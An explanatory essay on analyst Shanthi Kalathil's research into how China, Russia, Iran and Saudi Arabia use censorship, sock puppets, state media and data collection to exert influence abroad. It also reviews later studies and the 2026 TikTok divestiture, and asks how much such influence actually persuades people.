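# Shanthi Kalathil on authoritarian digital influence and the democratic response

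## Shanthi Kalathil and how her view of authoritarian influence formed

Shanthi Kalathil is an American foreign policy analyst who studies how authoritarian governments use information technology to keep control at home and gain influence abroad. She reported for the *Asian Wall Street Journal* in Hong Kong before joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Later she worked for the US Agency for International Development and the World Bank. By 2017 she was running the International Forum for Democratic Studies, a think tank inside the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), which the US Congress funds to support democracy abroad. Under President Biden she served on the National Security Council as Coordinator for Democracy and Human Rights. Her October 2020 article in the defence journal *PRISM*, "The Evolution of Authoritarian Digital Influence",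 treats this influence as a lasting condition of international security and draws on ideas she had been developing since the early 2000s.

Undated biographies published by the McCain Institute and the Alliance for Securing Democracy both list Kalathil as founder of MDO Advisors, a firm that helps organisations plan for geopolitical risk, and as a senior fellow at the University of Southern California's Annenberg Center on Communication Leadership and Policy. She is a visiting senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund, which houses the Alliance. She sits on the boards of the National Democratic Institute and Radio Free Asia, whose board she joined in July 2022.

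Kalathil uses *digital influence operations* as an umbrella term for online activity by which authoritarian states manipulate, censor or degrade information abroad for strategic ends. Because it includes censorship, the term is broader than *disinformation*, which is false or misleading information that someone spreads deliberately. People who pass on the same material unwittingly spread *misinformation*. In *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, groups of accounts act together while hiding who runs them. For example, a hundred profiles might pose as local voters but take instructions from one office. *Narrative laundering* makes an invented story look credible by having several outlets repeat and cite it. *Demand for disinformation* covers the psychological and political reasons people seek out, believe and share misleading content. *Democratic resilience* is the capacity of a democratic society,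 including its media, companies and civil groups, to withstand such operations without giving up civil rights. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, which governs the People's Republic of China.

### Does the internet undermine authoritarian rule?

Around 2000, American politicians of both parties expected the internet to loosen authoritarian rule. Ronald Reagan had predicted in 1989 that "the David of the microchip" would bring down totalitarianism, and Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to police the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Kalathil and Boas, in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), objected that hardly anyone had explained how this would happen. They argued that a network has no political effect until people use it, and that the effect then depends on who uses it, for what, and in what kind of country. Believers in the "virus of freedom" relied on a few striking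 protests, overlooked uses that might help a government, and assumed that the internet would stay as hard to control as it had been early on. There was also little statistical support for their view. The political scientist Pippa Norris had found across 179 countries that freedom rose with the number of internet users per head, but the relationship disappeared once she controlled for economic development.

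Kalathil and her co-author Taylor Boas, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, divided internet use into four areas: civil society, politics and the state, the economy, and the international sphere, which included exiles and foreign campaigners. In each area they looked for uses that challenged the regime and uses that strengthened it, without presuming either. They studied six fully authoritarian states (China, Cuba, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia) and two semi-authoritarian ones, Singapore and Egypt, where opposition parties could run in elections but could not really compete. For China and Cuba, they conducted interviews in the country and read laws, development plans and chat-room transcripts. The chapters on the other six are thinner because they rely on secondary literature and online material.

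China was the case that mattered most for Kalathil's later work. A Harvard study estimated that the government blocked about 19,000 websites. When Kalathil and Boas presented the book in Washington in January 2003, one audience member thought that figure too high and another said the firewall was easy to get through. Kalathil agreed that it was porous. She said the government did not want a perfect wall, because it also had regulation, policing, threats and arrests, which taught people to censor themselves. Companies also helped, and several, including Yahoo, had signed a supposedly voluntary pledge to keep "harmful" information off the internet. Going online did not make the public liberal, either. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, chat-room users demanded such a hard line that censors deleted the most nationalistic posts.

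Cuba's government got a similar result by nearly opposite means. It rationed access through institutions and offered everyone else a national intranet with e-mail at the post office, so it had little need to filter anything. Singapore had achieved, in Kalathil's words, "extensive Internet development with a negligible loss of political control." Some groups also used the internet to challenge governments. In Egypt the Muslim Brotherhood, which could not campaign under its own name, used its website to show voters which candidates belonged to it. Burmese exiles and foreign human rights groups organised online and got some companies to pull out of Burma, but they did not bring about political change there.

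Kalathil and Boas concluded that the internet is "not necessarily a threat" to authoritarian regimes, at least in the short to medium term. They did not claim to have settled the question for good, and they could not have, because they studied only governments that were still in power. Such a sample can show that autocracy and the internet coexist, but not how often the internet helps to bring an autocracy down. They left out Indonesia, where students had coordinated by e-mail before Suharto fell in 1998, because they distrusted cases made famous by anecdote and because the internet had barely arrived there at the time. Someone at the launch suggested that the optimists might look better over a longer period, once an opening came. Boas answered that this would be liberalisation, not democratisation.

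### From domestic control to influence abroad

Fourteen years later, China had more than 700 million internet users and the Party was still in charge. In *Beyond the Great Firewall*, Kalathil (2017) argued that the Chinese government was now using abroad what it had learned at home. By her account, domestic censorship works because it is spread out. Internet companies do most of it on their own platforms, the public has a general sense of which topics are off limits, and many agencies share the supervision. Private firms are allowed to innovate and grow rich as long as they keep politics within bounds. The government can offer the same bargain to foreign firms that want Chinese customers. Kalathil described three areas in which it was using this and related methods.

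One was the news media. In 2012 the *New York Times* and Bloomberg reported on the wealth of relatives of Xi Jinping and of Wen Jiabao, then the premier. The Chinese government blocked both organisations' entire websites, not just single pages. The *Times* lost money on the Chinese-language site it had just launched, and Bloomberg reportedly withheld a video meant to accompany its article. The firewall, which exists to control what people in China read, had become a way to punish publishers elsewhere. The government also spent nearly $9 billion on its own outlets for foreign audiences in 2009–10, by one estimate that Kalathil cites, and promised to train 1,000 African media workers a year in "constructive journalism", which is less critical of governments.

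Internet governance was the second area. Engineers, companies, civil groups and governments have run the internet together, which supporters call the multistakeholder model. The Chinese and Russian governments prefer "internet sovereignty", under which each state controls its part of the network and states settle common questions among themselves, for instance in the United Nations. Kalathil's report, published by NED's Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA), recounts how the two models clashed in 2012, when governments met to rewrite a telecommunications treaty from the 1980s. The United States argued that the treaty should not cover the internet. China rallied its allies, and 89 countries signed the new text while 55 refused. But the treaty binds only its signatories. At a UN review in 2015, Chinese diplomats got the word "multilateral" into the final document but failed to get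 "freedom of expression" and "democratic" removed.

Hollywood studios also adjusted films with Chinese censors in mind, which changed what audiences everywhere saw. China admitted 34 foreign films a year on terms that gave the studio a quarter of the box office. An official co-production was exempt from the quota and earned the foreign partner half, but it had to show "positive Chinese elements", and censors had to approve everything. Leaked Sony e-mails show how this affected scripts. In an early version of *Pixels*, aliens blow a hole in the Great Wall. Sony's chief representative in China wrote in 2013 that the scene might well pass but would not help the Chinese release, and advised against it. The finished film has no attack on the Wall. For *RoboCop*, Sony executives discussed changing every version, because bloggers would notice if only the Chinese one were different.

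The Hollywood evidence is the best of the three because it records people giving their reasons at the time, though it comes largely from one studio. Kalathil conceded that nobody knew how far the pressure on news coverage had worked, and she found the English-language Twitter feeds of Chinese state media clunky. She also saw no evidence that the state directed the film purchases of Wanda, the Chinese conglomerate that bought the studio Legendary. She thought it did not need to, because the company's aims and the government's were already compatible. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a purchase counts as influence whether or not anyone in government wanted it.

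### Surveillance and self-censorship inside democracies

Kalathil testified on Chinese influence in May 2017, December 2017 and March 2018. In May 2017 she spoke to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and much of what she added to the report concerned equipment and data. In *Media and Beyond*, Kalathil (2017) pointed out that the messaging service WeChat was gaining users abroad while its servers in China remained subject to Chinese surveillance and censorship rules. A ranking of 22 large technology and telecommunications companies had put WeChat's owner, Tencent, and the search company Baidu among the worst for freedom of expression and privacy. She expected the problem to spread to the "internet of things", meaning household and other objects that send and receive data. China intended to lead the world in making these objects, and its government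 was planning a "social credit" system that would pool personal data on its citizens. Homes in democracies might fill with devices whose makers had learned their privacy standards in China. She worded this as a forecast and had no case of a foreign household under surveillance in this way.

By March 2018, when she spoke before a House subcommittee, Kalathil was talking mainly about what people in democracies had become unwilling to say or publish. Her chief example in *Statement by Shanthi Kalathil* (Kalathil, 2018) was academic publishing. Cambridge University Press had agreed to block articles on Tibet, Tiananmen and similar subjects for readers in China, but reversed its decision when scholars protested. Springer Nature made a similar arrangement and kept to it, arguing that censoring a small percentage of its content in China kept the rest available there.

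Kalathil called this the "greater good" argument and noted that Silicon Valley firms also used it. She replied that the CCP cares only whether an institution will compromise its values, not how much it censors, and that each concession invites the next as the list of sensitive subjects keeps growing. She offered no direct evidence of how Party officials reason, and the publishers' argument has some force, since a Chinese scholar who can read most of a journal is better off than one who can read none of it. Her stronger point concerned readers outside China. When a prestigious press removes articles at the source, or a university leaves teaching about China to a Confucius Institute (a centre funded by the Chinese government) on undisclosed terms, international scholars appear to endorse the Party's version of history. She thought younger democracies were most exposed because they have few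 China specialists of their own who could object.

### Sharp power

By this time NED's researchers called the pattern *sharp power*, a term NED had set out in a December 2017 report. Sharp power is influence that works through censorship, manipulation and pressure. It differs from hard power, which works through military force, and from *soft power*, the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for the ability to affect others by attraction and persuasion. Analysts had long applied Nye's term to Chinese broadcasting and cultural centres, but Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig (2020) argued in *The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power* that it often fails to describe what authoritarian governments do abroad. Sharp power impairs free expression, neutralises independent institutions and distorts political debate, and whether it makes people like the government using it is secondary.

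They opened with two events of October 2019. The BBC found more than a thousand slanted edits across nearly two dozen Wikipedia articles on subjects sensitive to China. In Mandarin entries, the edits changed the Tiananmen massacre to "the June 4th incident" and Taiwan from "a state in East Asia" to a province of the People's Republic. China blocked Wikipedia for ordinary users, so the edits were almost certainly not meant for them. The same month, Daryl Morey, general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, tweeted in support of the protesters in Hong Kong. China's basketball association, media and corporate sponsors cut their cooperation with the Rockets and then with the National Basketball Association (NBA), and NBA officials and players distanced themselves from Morey. A later *Wall Street Journal* analysis indicated that online trolls had also targeted him.

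The evidence is much stronger in the Rockets case than in the Wikipedia case. The BBC could not prove who had made the Wikipedia edits. It found signs that they were not all spontaneous, and it quoted Chinese experts and an official at a Party-controlled publisher who had called for action on the encyclopedia's content. In the Rockets affair, much of the pressure was public and its results were visible. But it also provoked a row in the United States loud enough, Walker and his co-authors wrote, to help alert policymakers who had viewed China mainly as an economic story. Both targets were open to outside influence, because anyone may edit Wikipedia and an American sports league may earn its money wherever it likes. Walker and his colleagues held that this openness makes free institutions vulnerable, while the governments that exploit it keep their own systems closed.

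The article also applied the pattern Kalathil had traced in China to other states. Russia's Internet Research Agency, notorious for its part in American election campaigns, mainly trolls Vladimir Putin's opponents inside Russia. Critics of the Saudi and Emirati governments who had moved to Canada and Britain were targeted with spyware, probably by those governments. The Chinese company Huawei was selling camera networks for "safe cities" to municipalities in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

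### What changed between 2003 and 2020

In 2003 the international part of the study was mostly about pressure on authoritarian governments from exiles and campaigners abroad. By 2020 most of the pressure ran the other way. Kalathil's view of engagement had also hardened. She and Boas had thought it sensible to support online government services in authoritarian states, even where these posed no challenge to the rulers, and had warned that demands for rapid change could backfire. Seventeen years later, she and her co-authors blamed democracies for having engaged with China "unconditionally" while the CCP tightened its grip. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Kalathil and Boas had already written in their book that it was oversimplified to expect trade and technology alone to bring democracy.

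Her account of how control works hardly changed. In her account, governments get private companies to do much of the censoring, and uncertainty about the rules produces a good deal of the rest. The pledge that Yahoo signed, Sony's advice on the Great Wall and the NBA's embarrassment over one tweet are examples of the same mechanism at different distances from Beijing.

Her view of technology itself is less clear. In 2003 she and Boas criticised people who gave the internet a political character of its own. In the 2020 article she still holds that the effect of surveillance systems depends on local safeguards and on the people who use them, but she also describes authoritarian habits as "baked into" the world's technology and says that invasive technologies tend to favour authoritarian values. These positions can be reconciled, because she and Boas accepted in their book that whoever writes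 the code can build rules into it. Still, her emphasis has shifted, and so has her method. For the book, she and Boas looked in eight countries for uses of the internet that hurt authoritarian governments as well as uses that helped them. Her later work reports some failures, such as the clumsy Twitter feeds, but it mostly gathers instances of influence and never searches as systematically for failed attempts.

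## How authoritarian states use digital influence, according to the 2020 article

In *The Evolution of Authoritarian Digital Influence*, published in *PRISM*, Kalathil (2020) compared the Chinese methods she had been documenting with those of Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. She argued that these governments differ in their tactics and immediate aims but share an interest in making democracy look bad. In her view, they believe the survival of their own systems depends on discrediting democracy, and the internet has made this far cheaper.

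Kalathil limited the article to operations across borders, leaving out campaigns that governments run only against their own citizens. She also left out hacking, though she noted that it often accompanies influence operations. She did not fully examine how the big technology platforms help disinformation spread, beyond saying that other remedies would work less well without them. Her subject is still broad. Many people had come to equate foreign influence with bots (automated accounts) because bots had been so active around elections, and Kalathil thought this led to badly aimed responses. A government can also buy a news outlet, pressure advertisers or censor a platform that falls under its laws.

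Kalathil uses the phrase "new normal" only in the title, but she explains it in the last paragraph. She expected the problem to remain "a distinct feature of the international security environment for the foreseeable future", whether or not democracies found a good response. She was writing during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when false stories about the virus were widespread, but she held that the pandemic had only made an older pattern easier to see. She expected the problem to last because of changes in news, advertising and politics that she thought had left open societies exposed.

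### Why open societies became easier to reach

Kalathil argued that some traditional strengths of democracies had become weaknesses in a media system with fewer gatekeepers, although people had expected democracies to benefit from it. Competition between news outlets was supposed to improve quality, but struggling independent papers now compete with outlets funded by authoritarian governments. Under that pressure, an editor may look less closely at an outside contributor with hidden business ties to such a government. Platforms have taken the revenue that used to pay for local reporting, and disinformation sites pose as independent journalism without printing bylines or corrections.

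The platforms' business model adds to the problem. They sell attention, which favours sensational material no matter who made it, and they collect large amounts of data on each user. Those data allow *microtargeting*, which means sending a small group a message tailored to its members' traits. For example, a propagandist could show one video about a vaccine to anxious parents and another to people who distrust drug companies. Kalathil called this a "potential goldmine" for purveyors of disinformation, but she described no operation that had worked this way. She had firmer evidence of a black market in fake social media engagement, which researchers for NATO had studied.

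A false story also needs people who want to pass it on. Kalathil relied on a study that Samuel Woolley and Katie Joseff wrote for NED about demand for disinformation. They found that deeply polarised societies with little trust in the media may be more susceptible to disinformation. People there may share a misleading story because it confirms their politics or suits their mood, and a correction does little to change that.

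Anyone can exploit these weaknesses, and Kalathil acknowledged that populists in backsliding democracies do. To show that authoritarian states stand out in exploiting them, she cited an inventory by Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute. They named seven countries that had used online manipulation for foreign influence: China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Freedom House, which grades political and civil rights, rated five of them Not Free and one Partly Free. India was a democracy, and Kalathil did not discuss it further.

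### What each government does

Russia's methods seem to have served as a model for the others. Russian operators tried them at home and in Ukraine before using them farther away, and they may have set up Twitter accounts well before the elections they meant to influence. Kalathil cites a study of Russian military intelligence by Renée DiResta and Shelby Grossman of Stanford, which describes how operators launder a narrative. They create a sock puppet (a false persona) and a front website presented as independent. They place the persona's articles in outlets that share its politics, then spread the links through social media. Readers who see the story in several places may think it comes from separate sources. The study also describes "boosterism", which means repeating a view until it looks popular.

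Russian operators mislead people with both accurate information and invented stories. In Turkey, according to the political scientist Akin Unver, they took accurate information and stripped away its context until it supported Russia's objectives, a method known as "forced perspective". In sub-Saharan Africa they worked through private chat channels and hired local native speakers, which made the operations harder to trace. In Lithuania in 2020, hackers broke into a legitimate news site and posted a false report that a US soldier there had caught the coronavirus. Kalathil counted this among the Kremlin's efforts to turn Eastern Europeans against NATO. The case also shows how hard it is to discuss digital influence without discussing hacking, which she had set out to exclude.

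Iran's operators had used sock puppets since at least 2010. By early 2020, Facebook had identified about 2,200 Iranian accounts, pages and other assets, and Twitter had identified some 8,000 accounts that had sent roughly 8.5 million messages. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that these accounts typically exaggerated Iran's moral authority and played down its repression, whereas Russian accounts spread disinformation. The security company FireEye found English-language personas that used genuine news articles to promote Iran's interests. Like Russia's government, Iran's had tried out these methods at home. During the protests of January 2018, bots tried to discredit videos of rallies while pro-government accounts sent protesters to the wrong places.

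Saudi Arabia specialised in harassment. Troll farms, offices of people paid to post, attacked the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and other critics of the monarchy. After Saudi agents murdered him in October 2018, bot networks cast doubt on senior officials' involvement. In December 2019 Twitter removed 88,000 accounts managed by Smaat, a Saudi digital marketing company. The accounts mixed ordinary commercial posts with attacks on the government's critics and on Qatar, Iran and Turkey. A marketing firm is useful for this work because its advertising makes the political posts harder to notice.

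Kalathil thought China's aims were the broadest. She thought many observers misunderstood its efforts because they judged them by the dull tweets of its official media. Besides spreading messages, the Party was trying to shape technical standards, internet governance and foreign journalism, the subjects of her 2017 report. It was also running covert accounts. In 2019 Twitter took down a network that attacked the Hong Kong protesters. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found the operation hasty and unsophisticated, but its operators had reused older accounts, which suggested that people linked to the Chinese government had been active on Western platforms for at least two years. In March 2020 the news organisation ProPublica reported on more than 10,000 fake Twitter accounts with ties to the government. Some had been hijacked from real people and had switched from denigrating dissidents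 to posting disinformation about the coronavirus.

China also used open methods. State media praised China's handling of the pandemic and dwelt on American failures, while diplomats used their own accounts to suggest that the virus came from the United States. China's ambassador to France published a blog post that scolded European critics and recommended lessons from the Chinese system.

Kalathil also counted censorship on Chinese-owned apps as digital influence. The *Guardian* had reported in 2019 that TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, censored videos that displeased Beijing. WeChat removed content to fit the Chinese Communist Party's line while politicians in Australia and elsewhere were beginning to campaign on the app. A candidate who wants to reach Chinese-speaking voters on WeChat has to accept limits that a foreign party sets. Kalathil granted that people do not usually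 call this an influence operation, but she expected more of it because it attracts less notice than a fake account and removes topics from the conversation altogether.

The account is so broad that it includes some weak examples. Kalathil treated praise from pop stars as evidence of what the Party's propaganda apparatus could achieve. The article in her endnote is about the American rapper Cardi B, and Kalathil gave no evidence that anyone in China had prompted the rapper.

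### Italy in March 2020

Kalathil's best example of these methods used together is the Chinese campaign in Italy. Covid-19 had arrived there early and spread widely. Italy had also been the first major European country to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and the Five Star Movement, one of Italy's main parties, had long favoured warmer relations with Beijing. On 12 March a charter flight landed in Rome with nine Chinese aid workers and 31 tons of medical supplies.

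Francesco Bechis and Gabriele Carrer reported in the Italian magazine *Formiche* that, from 11 to 23 March, bots posted nearly half of the tweets with #forzaCinaeItalia ("Go China, go Italy") and more than a third of those with #grazieCina ("thank you China"). Bots and official Chinese accounts also spread a misleading video, later debunked, that appeared to show Italians chanting their thanks to China from their windows. That month, China's embassy in Rome became one of the ten most engaged-with accounts in a dataset kept by the Alliance for Securing Democracy.

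The supplies had arrived and many Italians were grateful, but the bots made the gratitude look larger than it was, and the video showed a scene that had not happened. More than half of the tweets under each hashtag came from accounts that the analysis did not class as bots. These figures are shares of tweets, so they do not indicate how many Italians saw the tweets or who controlled the bots. Russia promoted its own shipments to Italy in much the same way. Its supporters circulated a video of an Italian man replacing a European Union flag with a Russian one beside a sign thanking Putin, and other posts insinuated that EU countries had obstructed the aid.

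### Data and surveillance

Kalathil wrote only a few lines about surveillance. She saw early signs that the public's greater acceptance of health surveillance might help the Chinese government extend its monitoring at home and abroad. She added that partnerships then being set up in various places might help the government collect and process large amounts of data. For the partnerships, she cited a report on a dispute over AI surveillance in Marseille. She did not explain how such data would reach China or what anyone there would do with it.

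The think tank Kalathil had directed at NED later published a much fuller treatment, *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025). In it, Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations argued that collecting data is the first step towards other kinds of control, including propaganda made for particular audiences. He examined four technologies China is developing. AI surveillance helps the state interpret data it already has. Virtual-reality headsets and brain sensors produce new kinds of data, such as eye movements that hint at what a person feels. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects dissidents' messages, and a digital currency lets a central bank watch what people buy.

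Weber's most concrete example is the "city brain", a system that Chinese cities have used since 2016. It combines traffic cameras, energy meters and city records into a live model of the city, which officials watch from a command centre. In Hangzhou it clears a path through traffic for police cars, which helps in an emergency and also gives a protest less time to form. Language models allow finer censorship because they can detect a post that expresses anger at the government without using any of the banned words that older filters look for.

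Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued in 2019 that most other governments could not afford to copy this and would prefer Russia's cheaper mix of laws and intimidation. Weber replied that even Zimbabwe and Uganda had found the money, and that Chinese sellers offer free trials, subsidised prices and state loans. Ecuador paid in oil. By his count, Chinese AI surveillance products have reached more than eighty countries.

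Other sceptics say that China's control depends mainly on its police and informers, which other countries cannot import. Weber answered that many autocracies have plenty of both. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, while China a decade ago had fewer than one uniformed officer for every 700. He also pointed to training in Zambia, where Huawei engineers helped officials get into opposition politicians' phones after the officials had failed on their own. These replies show that the equipment spreads and can do harm, but not that buyers end up with China's system. Weber himself noted that some governments store huge amounts of footage and use it haphazardly, to go after one person at a time. Soon afterwards, Weber (2025) warned in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* that a cheap and capable Chinese language model would lower the cost of repression further.

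Weber treated consumer apps as another source of data. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, so he considered any data that TikTok, WeChat or the shopping app Temu collects abroad to be available to the Party. Officials could use it to write propaganda for particular foreign audiences. This explains how a foreign government might get the data for microtargeting, which Kalathil's passage on the subject had left out. Like Kalathil, Weber described this use of data as something the authorities are able to do.

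Witnesses made a similar legal argument in *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), the record of a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing on 30 April. Nigel Cory, a trade consultant, said that Chinese platforms handle roughly half of online retail sales in several large Southeast Asian markets. The Chinese state can legally obtain the data, no independent court can stop it, and no rule requires anyone to disclose when it does. That secrecy is a good reason for concern, but it also makes it much harder for outsiders to show that the state has used this power than to show that the power exists.

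The hearing's opening panel focused more on spying and war than on persuasion. Joseph Lin, who runs the company Twenty, said AI had made all the data China collects more valuable, because data that once sat unused can now be combined and searched. Phone records show who knows whom, and health or financial records show who is vulnerable to pressure. The witnesses disagreed about genetic data. Lin thought China's ultimate aim was to target people by their genes. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University passed on a colleague's view that targeted bioweapons are not a real risk, but that a relative's DNA could expose an undercover soldier's identity.

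### Who controls TikTok and WeChat now

The American government has acted on these worries most forcefully against TikTok. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China’s Digital Platforms* (2026) reports that a firm backed by China's internet regulator owns 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary that holds TikTok's core technology, a stake that comes with a board seat. It also reports that TikTok's chief executive told Congress in 2023 that ByteDance kept at least seven years of American users' data in China. In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting.

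The TikTok deal closed in January 2026 and created a separate company for the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to the founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, Axios reported in *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The new company stores American users' data in Oracle's cloud and decides which videos break the rules. It licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. TikTok's global business still runs advertising and online shopping in the United States, and ByteDance still runs the app elsewhere.

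Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, noted that this closely resembles a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) recalled that ByteDance employees had allegedly been able to see American data under that plan, and that attempts to audit the app had stalled because it contained so much code. In *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the Center for American Progress objected that the announcement gives outsiders too little information to judge whether the arrangement for the algorithm satisfies the law.

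In July 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) concluded that the ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer covers the app, because the joint venture operates independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the opinion for redefining ownership. On 10 August, White House budget director Vought (2026) lifted the restriction in a short memo, *Rescission of M-23-13*, which told agencies that they may use the app.

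In 2020, Kalathil criticized TikTok for censorship. The deal changes a lot for Americans on that point, because ByteDance no longer has the final say over what moderators remove. It also gives MGX, an investor from the United Arab Emirates, a stake and a seat on the board's security committee. Kalathil's article lists the UAE among twelve countries that spend heavily on digital influence operations. Nothing suggests that MGX has interfered with the app, but the 2024 law would not address that risk, because it applies only to countries that the United States classes as foreign adversaries.

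Tencent still owns WeChat. President Trump ordered restrictions on the app in August 2020, but courts blocked the order and the Biden administration replaced it the following year.

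## Whether the operations work and who is behind them

Kalathil's article covers what authoritarian governments post, buy and censor much more fully than how any of it affects people. She admitted this, writing that researchers could trace how far a story spread and into which networks, but that ways of measuring impact were "still evolving" and nobody had yet designed polls for the purpose. She also asked what should count as an impact. A changed vote would, but so might a slower change in the information people have to rely on.

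She nonetheless called the operations increasingly effective, and most of her evidence concerned the size of their audience. The English-language Facebook page of CGTN, China's state broadcaster, had 77 million followers, more than any other news site. The Oxford Internet Institute had found that state-backed English-language outlets from China, Russia, Iran and Turkey published less than independent outlets but could get ten times as much engagement. Her only figure about beliefs came from Serbia, where China had been promoting itself heavily. Four in ten Serbs thought China was their country's biggest donor, but the European Union was.

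### Reach and persuasion

A follower count doesn't show how many people an account has persuaded. Some followers may be fake, since Kalathil's own article describes a market in paid engagement, and others scroll past the posts or already liked China. Engagement is a better sign of attention, but it counts angry comments as well as approving ones. To show persuasion, a researcher needs to know what people believed beforehand, what they saw, and what they would have believed without seeing it. The Serbian poll provides none of this information. Serbs could have got the idea from their own politicians or newspapers. Kalathil also knew the figure only from a tweet that credited it to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

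In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) had much better data on the 2016 American election. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected the posts in their feeds. They could check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more than others did.

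By one rough estimate, 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Internet Research Agency, but 1% of survey respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to vote for Donald Trump, received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

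Eady and his co-authors found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. Their central estimate for the vote was a 0.18 percentage point loss for Trump, with a range from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A 0.8-point gain is about the size of his margin in Wisconsin, though Hillary Clinton would also have needed other states to win.

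The study has limits that matter for Kalathil's argument. Eady and colleagues did not claim to measure cause and effect, because users were not randomly assigned to see the Russian posts. They looked only at Twitter and left out the hacking of political opponents. They also pointed out that a campaign can succeed by provoking a domestic dispute about the campaign itself. Surveys of individual users would miss that effect, which would be an impact in Kalathil's wider sense.

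The best evidence on the other side is an experiment by Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2023), reported in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, which showed real government videos to people in 19 countries on six continents. A member of the team described the design in The Diplomat's *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024). The researchers randomly assigned 6,276 people to watch two Chinese videos, two American ones, one of each, or two nature films. The Chinese videos were clearly labeled by source and factually accurate, though slanted. China's political model was preferred to the American one by 16% of those who watched the nature films and 54% of those who watched the Chinese videos. For China's economic model, the figures were 30% and 58%. Among people who saw one video from each country, 32% preferred China's political model and 40% its economic model.

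The journal version, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), describes the result more modestly, reporting that the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Both descriptions can be right if many people started near the middle, because a moderate shift would then change which model a large share of them preferred.

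It is also unclear what these people had come to prefer. Mazzocco (2023) reports in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that among viewers who saw only nature films, 43% believed that China had a democratic political system and 48% that its citizens had a right to free speech. The Chinese videos led viewers to see China as more democratic as well as more competent. Some viewers therefore chose "the China model" while thinking it more democratic than it is, so the propaganda succeeded without quite converting them to autocracy. The American videos had less room to change opinions, since most people already favoured the American system. The researchers asked their questions after the videos, and Mazzocco called for research on whether such effects last.

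Mattingly's team tested how a government's message affects people who watch it, while Eady's team studied what happened when such messages competed with everything else in a feed. A campaign has to win attention in the feed and then persuade the people who watch. Work on CGTN cited in *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) found that the people CGTN persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it.

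Incerti and his co-authors then built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Most could skip videos. Some feeds contained clips from Chinese state media, and others had clips from influencers who praise China but have no declared tie to its government. The influencer clips improved opinions of China and the state media clips worsened them, even though people watched both for about equally long. On a four-point scale, each extra minute of influencer videos raised opinions by 0.1 points, and each extra minute of state media lowered them by 0.05. The clips that most harmed China's image criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power.

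This is a good reason not to assume CGTN has persuaded its followers. It doesn't contradict the 19-country result, because the United States was not among the 19 and the videos were different. The influencers didn't change behaviour either, since their viewers were as likely as anyone else to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen.

Kalathil's definition includes control of a local news outlet, a method many others leave out, and the closest test of it is a field experiment in Taiwan. In 2008 a Taiwanese businessman with large interests in mainland China bought the *China Times* group, and its coverage turned towards Beijing. Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, recruited voters before the January 2020 election and gave half of them access to a website carrying the group's political news. The others got its entertainment news or nothing.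 For two weeks he sent the website users daily reminders, and he offered about five dollars to those who averaged three minutes a day on the site.

Access to the political news raised support for Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing preferred, by 12.2 percentage points compared with the other groups. The effect came from people with no party affiliation and those already friendly to China. Sceptics did not become more supportive of Han, and some signs suggest they came to dislike him and China more. Many voters were undecided that year because Han was an unusual candidate, so the same coverage might have less effect in another election.

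Kao estimated that the group's website added 1.7 points to Han's share of the vote, in an election he lost by more than 18. The estimate is shaky because it uses web traffic from 2024–25 and assumes that people who find an article by chance respond like participants with a financial reason to keep reading. The experiment is stronger, although only 949 of the 2,077 people who began it completed the final survey. It supports Kalathil's view that bots are a poor guide to the whole problem, because a familiar newspaper moved undecided voters over two weeks, while Eady's team found no such movement from months of Russian tweets.

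### Has AI made influence cheap?

Kalathil wrote that discrediting democracy online had become "radically cheaper" in recent years, but she gave no prices, and her article does not discuss generative AI. Some evidence unrelated to AI supports her claim. Incerti and colleagues estimated that the typical pro-China influencer on TikTok earns between $400 and $800 a month from the videos. If the audience already funds this propaganda, a government may not need to pay for it.

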